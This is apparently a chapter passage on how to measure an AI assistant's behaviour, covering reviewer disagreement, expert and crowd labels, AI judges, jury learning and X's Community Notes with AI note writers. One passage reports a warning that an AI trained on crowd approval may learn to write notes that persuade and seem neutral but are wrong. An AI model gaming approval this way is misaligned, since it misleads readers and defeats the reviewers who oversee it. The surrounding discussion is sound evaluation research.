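The reliability of a record of reviewers' unaided judgments depends on who the reviewers are. Jain and colleagues could score their crowd workers against trained fact-checkers because a sentence about, for example, phosphorus in lakes is either accurate or not. Many conversations raise other kinds of questions, and a reviewer who answers one kind well may be no help with another.

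OpenAI has published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to answer a frightened user who says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply says that no aircraft can do this, takes the fear seriously, offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. Any crowd worker can check the factual claim about aircraft, but judging whether the reply is safe for someone who may be psychotic requires knowledge of professional standards, which a psychiatrist has and a crowd worker usually doesn't.

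Other disagreements are about values. A user might tell the invented assistant that prayer cured their flu, and it might reply that it is glad the prayer helped. Two reviewers could agree on all the medical facts and still disagree about whether the assistant confirmed a false belief or was just polite about someone's faith. No expert can settle that question, so the developer needs reviewers from groups that see the matter differently, and a rule for handling their disagreements.

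So the developer could give the antibiotics conversations to crowd workers with good sources, questions about drug interactions to pharmacists, and the prayer conversation to a mixed panel. An AI system could sort the conversations without revealing any verdict, as long as reviewers can hand a conversation to someone else if it needs a different reviewer.

### How much groups differ

Most labelling projects collect three to five ratings per conversation, too few to compare groups of raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more for *DICES Dataset*, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one set, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations. In another, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. Disagreement remained high after the researchers removed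 careless raters.

Individuals disagree within any group, so the important question is how much group membership adds. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. Only 8 of 1,062 candidates qualified, the larger DICES set among them. For each dataset they fitted a model of this form:

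rating = overall average + rater's usual harshness + item's severity + effect of the rater's group + remainder

They took cultural zones from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped predict their ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. But the effect was usually small. Adding cultural zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 4.6% on average across the eight datasets, and by 18.5% at most. Most of the variation was between people in the same cultural and demographic categories.

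An effect that is small on average can still decide particular cases. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into quadrants and looked for items that the majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. One was an angry comment about the Catholic Church, which all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found offensive and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. About 10% of items in most of the datasets met this definition. In the DICES dataset, 130 of 990 conversations did, and for 107 of those the quadrant was the one that contains India.

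The 10% figure is rough. It counts any split that is more likely real than not, and falls to about 3% if a split must be more than 70% likely to be real. A quadrant also needs only three raters to count. If every rater had the same one-in-three chance of calling an item unsafe, two groups of three would meet the definition about 19% of the time by luck. Most items had many more raters, so luck is unlikely to explain all the splits. The datasets also consist largely of provocative material, so the share of splits in an assistant's ordinary traffic is probably much lower.

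Groups also differ in which models they like. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk with 21 models and score the replies from 1 to 100. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret because participants chose their own topics and the rankings were unstable in samples of 100 people.

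A simulation with the same data is more useful for deciding whom to recruit. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 Americans, let them choose a model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Models chosen by 100 white participants suited the whole population slightly better than models chosen by a representative 100, but they suited non-white participants worse, which an average across everyone would not show. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite of four.

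For a newer study, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies about gender-related topics from a model without safety filters. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than white participants. (The percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, which makes them sound larger than they are.)

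People within each of these groups didn't agree much either. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group they tested. A panel with one woman, one conservative and one Black reviewer would therefore mostly record the opinions of three individuals. To learn how a group sees the prayer conversation, the developer needs many reviewers from that group.

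### When the crowd and the experts disagree

The 350 DICES conversations also had a label from one of Google's trust and safety specialists, which five others then checked. This label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the conversations: the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%.

The crowd appeared to miss nearly a third of the dangers, but part of that gap may come from a different definition of what is unsafe. Some of it may well come from expertise, since a specialist will know warning signs that others don't. But these specialists also write the guidelines for raters, and the guidelines covered matters such as endorsing brands, which an ordinary user might not think of as unsafe at all. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from expertise and how much from the definition.

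Which label to use depends on what the developer wants to claim. The policy specialists' labels are almost correct by definition for reporting how often the assistant breaks company policy. They are less suited to estimating how often users would consider an answer harmful, because the specialists are a small and unusual sample of users. If a developer switched from one kind of reviewer to the other between two measurements, the reported rate could jump sharply even if the assistant hadn't changed.

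### How often experts agree with each other

In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical answers, physicians judge whether a model's response meets a written criterion, such as whether it asks for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. They answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, which is much weaker than the raw 77.5% agreement suggests. OpenAI used a different measure and reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians.

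Replacing a few outlying graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and the criterion they were applying accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case and from chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the overall rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points.

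The odds that two physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously phrased, but no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. The developer can address missing context, for instance by showing reviewers the earlier messages, though it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Predicting disagreement from the text is harder. The best attempt scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, so asking two physicians is still the surest way to find out whether they will disagree.

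The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's responses to people in distress agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. How much agreement to expect by chance depends on the mix of responses. If half were undesirable, clinicians would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If one in five were undesirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

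A smaller study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), found much worse agreement. Three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight factors. Their intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm and best on ADHD.

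Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested that this was because the psychiatrists had different priorities. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and another paid most attention to cultural background. Each applied their own approach consistently, so the researchers argue that the differences are not random errors and that a larger panel would not remove them.

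Ratings from three psychiatrists can show that this kind of disagreement exists, but not how common it is. The intraclass correlation could also be low even among fairly like-minded raters if the responses were all of similar quality, because there would be little real variation to detect. The consistent gaps between the psychiatrists are harder to explain this way.

Experts can also write the criteria and let other people apply them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement between non-clinician raters who used criteria developed with psychologists and psychiatrists for responses to users with psychosis. Perhaps people without their own clinical philosophy find it easier to stick to someone else's rubric. That makes their labels repeatable, but they will also repeat any mistake in the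 rubric and may not notice when the rubric doesn't fit the person in the conversation.

### What this means for an AI judge

Developers often train an AI judge on expert labels, or test it against them. Suppose each physician answers a yes-or-no medical question correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two physicians will then agree in 74.5% of cases (0.85² + 0.15²). A judge that was always right would agree with any one of them only 85% of the time, and one that agreed 74.5% of the time could be wrong as often as they are. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, which is evidence that it can replace one more physician of the same kind, but not that its verdicts are right.

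If the experts disagree about what a good answer is, there may be no right answer for the judge to find. Suppose three psychiatrists rate a reply 5, 3 and 1 out of five. A judge trained on averages will learn to give it a 3, the same score as a reply that all three found mediocre. Someone reading the judge's output can't tell whether the experts agreed that the reply was mediocre or whether one thought it excellent and another thought it dangerous. That difference matters a good deal in a conversation about suicide.

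The developer can avoid some of this by openly deciding which clinical approach the assistant should follow and writing it into the rubric. It can also train the judge to predict the distribution of experts' verdicts, so that ratings of 5, 3 and 1 produce a warning instead of a 3. It shouldn't treat a judge's confident single verdict as a sign that experts would agree.

### Majority vote and its limits

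The simplest way to combine reviewers is to take the verdict that most of them give. When they err independently, this works very well. Take five reviewers who are each right 75.1% of the time, like the unassisted crowd workers in the fact-checking study. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.751³ × 0.249² + 5 × 0.751⁴ × 0.249 + 0.751⁵ = 0.263 + 0.396 + 0.239 = 0.898

The calculation gives about 90%. The real majorities of Jain and colleagues, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, reached 80.6%, and even the 84.7% in their appendix is well below 90%. Counting ties as "inaccurate" may have lowered their result slightly, but the main problem is that the calculation assumes all sentences are equally hard and reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

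Unequal difficulty alone could produce a gap of this size. In an invented example, reviewers are right 88% of the time on three-quarters of the sentences and 36% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the first page anyone finds on those is misleading. Their average is still 75%. A majority of five is right 98.6% of the time on the easier sentences but only 25% of the time on the hard ones, because voting amplifies whatever most people tend to think. The majority's overall accuracy is about 80%, so a crowd can be good on average and gain little from voting.

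Adding reviewers would make this worse. With 25 reviewers per sentence, the majority would be right almost every time on the easier sentences and about 7% of the time on the hard ones, or about 77% overall. The same effect made majorities of seven miss more cancerous cells than individual students did.

Shared sources have a similar effect. If all five reviewers consult the same web page, they may contribute little more than one opinion. So a developer with money for five crowd verdicts on a difficult medical claim would usually do better to buy one from a pharmacist. On easy claims, it could stop once two reviewers agree and save the rest of its budget for conversations where reviewers disagree.

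### Weighting reviewers by reliability

A majority vote counts a careless reviewer as much as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating which reviewers are reliable without knowing any right answers. It starts with provisional answers, for example from a majority vote. It uses them to estimate how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake, then recalculates the answers with more weight on the reviewers who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

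When both answers are equally likely beforehand and a reviewer is equally good at recognising each, the right weight for their vote is the logarithm of their odds of being correct, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that they are correct. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One 95% reviewer therefore outvotes seven 60% reviewers who all disagree with them.

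When a behaviour is rare, it is more important that the method also estimates how common each answer is. If three reviewers each recognise 80% of bad conversations and 95% of clean ones, a "bad" verdict multiplies the odds that a conversation is bad by 16 (0.80 / 0.05), and a "clean" verdict multiplies them by about 0.21 (0.20 / 0.95). Two "bad" verdicts and one "clean" one multiply the odds by about 54 (16 × 16 × 0.21).

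| Verdicts of three reviewers | Chance that a flagged conversation is bad | Chance that an unflagged conversation is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Two "bad", one "clean" | 83% | 0.5% |
| Three "bad" | 99.7% | 29% |

Both columns show the same votes, but about 1 in 12 flagged conversations in the running example is bad, compared with only 1 in 10,000 unflagged ones. A simple majority rule would count a conversation as bad whenever the vote was two to one for "bad". Among unflagged conversations, nearly all of these results would be false alarms, and a single one in the sample would raise the weekly estimate by about a fifth. An expert should therefore check any unflagged conversation that the crowd votes bad, even if the vote is unanimous.

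Dawid and Skene's method estimates each reviewer's reliability mainly from agreement with the others, so a mistake that most reviewers share makes them all look reliable. If one pharmacist and nine crowd workers review the same drug questions, and the crowd workers share a misconception, the method may rate the pharmacist as unreliable. The developer can guard against this by estimating reliability from conversations with known answers instead.

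The method also assumes that each conversation has one true label. In the prayer conversation, it would treat a minority with a consistent view as people who keep making the same error, and give their labels less weight. This is reasonable for inattentive workers but very hard to defend for a religious minority, and nothing in the output would show that it had happened.

### Keeping the disagreement, and choosing a jury

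For questions of value, the developer can store every verdict and report the split. Suppose five reviewers read each of the 500 sampled flags. All five agree that 41 conversations confirm a false belief, and two of the five say the same of another 20, like the one about prayer. A majority vote would leave out those 20. Counting each as 0.4 adds 8 to the 41, which raises the weekly estimate of 890 conversations by about 170. The developer could also publish both totals and say that the difference depends on how religious belief is treated. Giving weight to the minority would be a mistake on a plain question of fact, where two dissenters out of five are probably wrong.

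Keeping raters' disagreements may also help when developers use ratings to train a model. Ali and colleagues trained seven models on the same toxicity ratings, which they combined in five ways. Using every rating separately lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, which was 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from using the majority vote. Using only the replies on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039.

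The advantage more likely comes from keeping how strongly the minority objected, which a majority vote discards, than from having more ratings. Averaging also reduces the roughly three ratings for each reply to one, but it did nearly as well as keeping them all, at 0.229. The results cover one kind of content, and another AI model scored the toxicity, so the 53% may not apply to other behaviours.

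When reviewers disagree, someone has to turn their judgments into a decision. One option, called bridging, is to accept only judgments supported by people who usually disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes another, in which the designer states whose judgments should count. Using a dataset rated by many labellers from different groups, a model learns to predict how each labeller would judge a new item. The designer then allots the seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men. The system draws many juries with this composition, predicts every juror's verdict, averages the verdicts within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

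In the prayer example, suppose 80% of non-religious reviewers and 10% of religious ones would say that the assistant confirmed a false belief. On a jury of twelve with eight non-religious members, an average of 6.8 jurors would say so, and the conversation would count as bad. With six of each, the average would be 5.4 and the conversation would not count as bad, even though the views within each group are the same.

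No statistical method can determine who should sit on the jury. The developer might match the jury to its users or give more seats to the people whom a mistake would hurt most, and these choices can lead to different verdicts. A simple majority vote also uses a jury, made up of whoever happened to sign up for the work. Gordon and colleagues' approach at least lets others see and dispute the choice.

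### Can AI stand in for missing reviewers?

Because the jurors in this system are predictions, a developer might ask whether it needs people at all. If it has no reviewers from Nigeria, it could ask a model to judge as a Nigerian would. This would cost very little, and nobody would have to read upsetting material.

The results so far are discouraging. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), researchers told a small Gemma model to rate images as a member of a particular group would, such as an Asian woman of Generation X. Its ratings matched the real group's slightly better than they did without this instruction, but not consistently. Saakyan and colleagues tested how well four models predicted the verdicts of raters in each of their cultural quadrants. They trained two of the models on human ratings and only prompted the others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On two datasets, the models did better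 than always answering "unsafe" would. On the only dataset with raters from all four quadrants, they did not consistently do better, and for two quadrants every model did about as badly as that strategy or worse.

All of these models were small, and larger ones may do better, but the developer could find out only by recruiting people from the missing group and comparing their answers with the model's. People within each group also agreed little with one another, so there may be no single view for a model to imitate. A model that always gives the same "Nigerian" answer would hide that disagreement.

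The case for replacing experts is weaker than it first looks. GPT-4.1's results on HealthBench support it, as does *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, which found a single AI judge promising when tested against the human raters' consensus on psychosis. The single judge did slightly better than a jury of several models, so adding models doesn't guarantee better judgments. But the raters were not clinicians, so matching their consensus doesn't show that a psychiatrist would agree with the judge.

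Average agreement can also hide serious conflicts. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), GPT-4o and clinicians rated how chatbots responded to users at risk of suicide. In the most common disagreement, about 46 of 232, GPT-4o rated the potential for harm as high and the clinician rated the response as best practice. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that AI judges broadly followed human experts' ratings of mental health conversations but tended to score too leniently. The developer therefore can't assume that a judge will always err on the side of caution, and has to measure its errors for each kind of conversation.

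AI may be more useful for finding the conversations that a mixed panel should read. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to tell contested items, which only one quadrant found unsafe, from items that every quadrant found safe. The better model had an F1 score of 0.72. This is a modest improvement, since half the items were contested and marking all of them as contested would have scored 0.67. Contested items would also be much rarer in real traffic. Even a weak filter can be useful, though, because it can save the panel some time while people still give the verdicts. As with the AI judge, people would also have to check a random sample of the conversations the filter didn't select.

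## Letting people who disagree judge AI-written notes

Bridging has had its longest public trial on X (formerly Twitter), whose Community Notes service began as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes, with sources, on posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If an algorithm finds support among people who usually disagree, X displays the note under the post for everyone. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar services. Since September 2025, developers have also been able to run AI systems that write notes on X, which labels them as AI-written. These systems write much of the text, but only people can rate the notes, so raters with opposing views still decide which ones the public sees.

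### How the bridging algorithm works

The algorithm converts the three possible ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. It then tries to predict every rating with one formula, which Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out:

predicted rating = overall mean + reviewer leniency + note helpfulness + (reviewer viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Leniency is a reviewer's general tendency to call notes helpful. The algorithm adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions come close to the real ratings, without any information about reviewers' politics. Reviewers who keep liking the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers. On X, these numbers closely follow political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right. A note that the right prefers also gets a positive viewpoint number. The algorithm attributes as much of the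 ratings as it can to viewpoint, and a note's helpfulness is the approval that remains.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.20, every reviewer is averagely lenient (0), and viewpoints are −1 on one side and +1 on the other. If 65% of reviewers on each side find a note helpful and the rest do not, the prediction has to be 0.65 for both. The note's viewpoint is then 0 and its helpfulness is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. For a second note, which 90% of one side and 10% of the other find helpful, two equations have to hold:

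0.90 = 0.20 + helpfulness + viewpoint

0.10 = 0.20 + helpfulness − viewpoint

Adding them gives a helpfulness of 0.30, and the viewpoint is 0.40. The divisive note scores lower, as it would in a simple average if the two sides were the same size (50% against 65%). The result differs from ordinary voting when one side outnumbers the other. If 80 of 100 reviewers belong to the side that likes the divisive note, 74 approve of it, and in an ordinary vote it beats the note with 65% support. Its helpfulness is still 0.30, because the algorithm fits each side separately.

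X often revises its code, but its documentation has long put the basic display threshold at 0.40, so the first note would meet it and the second would not. The algorithm also penalises scores far from zero, which holds back notes with few ratings. If the penalty worked like one extra rating that put a note's helpfulness at zero, the first note would score 0.375 after five ratings and 0.41 after ten. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X displays it and about five before it can get an unhelpful verdict, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, describes a further filter that holds a note back when its early support comes mainly from one side, even if dozens of people have rated it and most liked it.

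### Training the writers on the crowd's ratings

In 2025, Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed that people and AI systems write notes for the same pool and that only people rate them. The ratings would also train the AI, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. As in ordinary preference training, a second model would predict people's ratings and supply the reward. But it would predict separately how each kind of reviewer would rate a draft, and the system would combine these predictions into an expected helpfulness score.

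A draft would therefore get little reward if only one side approved of it. But the reward would still measure approval, and Li and colleagues warn that an AI trained on it may learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. A more capable AI could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, which would make its errors harder to spot.

Li and colleagues name three other risks. Human writers may lose interest if AI does most of the writing, and the volume of notes may overwhelm raters. AI-written notes may converge on a bland, inoffensive style, so the researchers suggest rewarding novelty as well as predicted helpfulness. They also suggest showing reviewers a debate between two AIs about a note to help them catch errors, though a debate between untrained AIs did not help Jain and colleagues' crowd workers.

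X's team has since built something close to the proposal. Its Community Writer uses two versions of the Grok model, and the team trained one of them on data about what people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues do not describe the training in enough detail to tell whether it used simulated reviewers.

Predictions of human ratings also determine which drafts people see. In four weeks of June 2026, 682,889 posts entered the largest of the feeds that X supplies to AI writers. A model that predicts whether a post will end up with a helpful note kept 116,649 of them. The writing models drafted notes for 76,787 of these, and notes for 8,981 posts passed further filters. People's ratings led X to display notes on 946. People judged every displayed note, but they had no say on the 99% of posts for which the software submitted nothing. Another model checks the ratings on submitted notes every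 minute and can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings.

Human writers help check this selection because they can write about any post they like. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a person had written a successful note, and 55.8% remained after the first model's selection. The model had therefore discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed that people later corrected successfully. If human writers stopped writing notes, X would lose its evidence of what the software misses.

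### A field test of an AI writer

Li and Bakker (2026) made the most careful comparison of AI and human notes in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post users had flagged, one model searched the web and X for evidence. A second model screened out posts that didn't need a note, declining 29.0% as unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% for lack of evidence. For the rest, it wrote a note without seeing what anyone else had written. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

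Reviewers of every political leaning rated the AI's notes more favourably:

| Reviewers' leaning | AI notes, helpful | Human notes, helpful | AI notes, not helpful | Human notes, not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

The AI notes had their smallest advantage among raters on the right, so their average ratings differed more between left and right (6.4 points) than those of human notes (0.6 points). Individual human notes weren't necessarily more even-handed, since some may have pleased the left and others the right, and these differences would cancel out in the average.

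X displayed 13.07% of the AI's notes, despite their better ratings, and 18.02% of the human ones. It judged 1.12% of the AI's notes and 4.13% of the human ones unhelpful. The remaining 86% of the AI's notes and 78% of the human ones got no verdict.

The AI's notes were probably displayed less often because they arrived late. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at once. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings (the median was 51 for human notes and 22 for the AI's), which reduces the effect of the algorithm's penalty on them. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, Li and Bakker found that almost equal shares were displayed, 27.9% of the AI's and 27.0% of people's. The shares were also close when the two notes appeared within an hour of each other (21.6% and 22.8%), though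 that comparison covered only 405 notes.

The AI did worse because its notes came late, but correcting for this doesn't show that it was much better. Li and Bakker recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI averaged 0.21 and humans 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. By X's ordinary scores, the AI's note beat the human one in 52.3% of pairs, or 46.4% when every post counted equally. Overall, the AI's notes were about as good as the human notes on the same posts, and less often disliked.

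Purnell's figures look far better for AI. From September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of notes from all AI writers and 8.9% of human notes. But AI writers work on posts that users have already flagged, where notes of any kind tend to be displayed more often. The human notes in Li and Bakker's study were also on flagged posts, and X displayed 18% of them, twice the human average across the service. Much of the AI's lead in Purnell's data could therefore come from the choice of posts.

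Tests outside the live service can exaggerate the quality of AI notes even more. In *Better with Experience*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge compare their system's health notes with human ones, and it preferred the system's in 89.6% of cases. When reviewers on X had rated both one of Li and Bakker's AI notes and a human note on the same post, 71% of comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies tested different AI writers and the crowd had rejected half of the human notes in the health set. Still, they are a reason not to use an AI judge's preference to predict what a divided crowd will accept.

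Reviewers on X can also tick reasons for their ratings. They cited good sources more often for AI notes than for human ones (58.2% against 51.2%), and complained of bias or argumentativeness less often. Reviewers who found fault with a note were about equally likely to call it incorrect whether AI or a person had written it, but they were more likely to say it wasn't needed if AI had written it (36.6% against 25.7%). This was often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

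### Revising notes with the crowd's help

In February 2026, X added "collaborative notes", which an AI drafts and then revises in response to people's ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The final versions scored better than the first drafts, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes were displayed, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of those by people alone.

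Too few people rated the collaborative notes. The median one had 5 reviewers across all its versions, compared with 23 for a human note. X treats each revision as a new note that has to gather ratings from scratch, and only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second. The posts may also have been harder cases, since 76.5% of them had no other kind of note.

The participants were mostly experienced, and they were more polarised than reviewers elsewhere on the service. The AI adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. Suggestions from people with strongly partisan rating histories were associated with smaller improvements. Letting participants suggest changes to the wording improved the notes, but it used up the ratings needed to approve them.

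### What has become of the four risks

The evidence on whether AI-written notes overload reviewers is fairly encouraging. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. Purnell calculated that AI writers needed 304 ratings per displayed note and human writers needed 908. Both comparisons favour AI partly because AI writers work on flagged posts. The Community Writer also saves ratings by withdrawing weak notes early.

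It is less clear whether AI is driving human writers away. Purnell found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month until March 2026 and concluded that AI notes were adding to human notes rather than replacing them. The AI share then grew quickly. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Keith Coleman, who leads the service at X, replied that the growing number of visible AI notes shows that people clearly value them.

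Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of displayed notes rose 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. If the Community Writer's share was still 52% in September, as it was in June, everyone else together produced at most 48% of 1.86 times the old number, or about 89% of the old number. Displayed notes by people would then have fallen by at least a tenth. This is a rough calculation from figures for different months, and a fall need not mean that people have lost interest. Of the posts that were successfully noted, 42% have only AI notes, which Miller and colleagues interpret as people seeing a good AI note and moving on. The figure would be the same if people had stopped trying because the AI usually wrote a note before they could.

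Note writing was already concentrated before AI joined. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. But a thousand prolific volunteers have different interests and blind spots, while one piece of software that writes half the displayed notes brings the same ones to every note. Li and Bakker found a hint of sameness in the sources cited. Their AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of notes by people, who cited posts on X more than four times as often as the AI did. None of these studies tested whether notes as a whole have become more alike.

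There is very little evidence on persuasive but wrong notes. Miller and colleagues judge their AI writer by whether people rate its notes helpful, and report no independent fact-check. They cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That study predates AI writers trained to win approval, so it cannot show that notes people approve of still tend to be accurate.

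### Using bridging to oversee an assistant

The developer of the invented assistant could use the same algorithm to decide whether a conversation really confirms a false belief. Having ten reviewers check each of the 10,890 weekly flags would take 5,445 hours, or about 136 full-time people, compared with 14 people if one reviewer checked each flag. On X, volunteers do this work for free, and a displayed note can reach millions of readers, whereas a verdict on a private conversation concerns one user.

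It makes more sense to reserve bridging for disputes about values. If 20 of every 500 flags resemble the conversation about prayer and flu, there are about 436 such flags a week, and ten readings of each would take 218 hours. The developer could save more time by having a panel of people who disagree judge a few dozen typical cases, then adding the panel's decisions to the rubric. Reviewers could then apply those decisions to thousands of conversations without showing each private exchange to ten strangers.

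The algorithm also has to find the division that matters for the verdict being judged. X's algorithm finds the one that best explains its reviewers' past ratings, which is mostly left against right. Suppose, as before, that 80% of non-religious reviewers and 10% of religious ones say the assistant confirmed a false belief about prayer. If three-quarters of reviewers on each political side are non-religious, 62.5% on both sides will say so. With the numbers used earlier, the verdict scores 0.425 and passes the threshold, although 90% of religious reviewers reject it. To detect the religious division, the developer would have to know in advance that religion matters here, recruit reviewers accordingly, and collect enough ratings from each of them. Where reviewers differ mainly as individuals, as Saakyan and colleagues found for safety ratings, there may be no stable division to bridge.

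Even with a suitable panel, many cases would stay open. *GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 92% of notes on US politics had no verdict in data collected up to September 2025. Fu and colleagues found that 87% of health notes had none. A paid panel would solve part of this, because a developer can assign more reviewers to notes with few ratings, and 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten. The other 46% were undecided despite having at least ten ratings.

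On X, leaving a note undecided is arguably cautious, because the note then stays off the post. But if the panel can't agree whether an assistant's reply is acceptable, the assistant keeps giving it until someone at the company decides otherwise. The developer also can't leave undecided conversations out of its estimate of how common the behaviour is, because they are likely to be the more contentious ones.

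Finally, people who disagree about politics can share a mistake. If most reviewers on both sides believed that antibiotics cure flu, bridging would give the assistant's false answer a high score. Singh and colleagues point out that reviewers also reject accurate notes because they answer the wrong claim or lack the evidence reviewers expect. Questions of fact therefore still need an expert or a good source.

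Li and colleagues respond that professional fact-checking is slow and that large parts of the public distrust it. They argue that trust in a note depends on who evaluates it, so a diverse crowd can make a correction acceptable to people who would dismiss an expert's. Notes also change behaviour. Miller and colleagues cite research by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. These are strong reasons to use bridging when the aim is to persuade a divided public. But broad acceptance can't replace a check of the facts when a developer is measuring how often its assistant is wrong.

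Defenders also point to the service's openness. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so Purnell, De and colleagues, and Li and Bakker could all test the system from outside. An assistant's developer would find this hard to copy because it can't publish private conversations. It could publish the rubric, a set of invented conversations and the panel's anonymised verdicts on them. Outsiders could then at least see where reviewers disagreed and recalculate the result with the reviewers divided along a different line.

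## Tracking behaviour across months and model versions

Once the developer has a rubric, an AI judge and reviewers, it can repeat the measurement every month. If the estimate rises from 1,000 bad conversations a week to 1,300, the cause may be a change in the model or any of three other changes, and each needs its own check.

| What may have changed | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model | Send the same prompts to the old and new versions |
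| The mix of users and topics | Recalculate the new rate using the old mix |
| The rubric | Number each version, and label the same conversations under both |
| The AI judge | Have the new judge rescore conversations that the old one scored |

### Sending every version the same prompts

The developer can test the model alone by sending a fixed set of prompts to every version with the same settings. If the same judge applies the same rubric to all the answers, a difference too large to be chance most likely comes from the model or from the standing instructions the company adds to each conversation.

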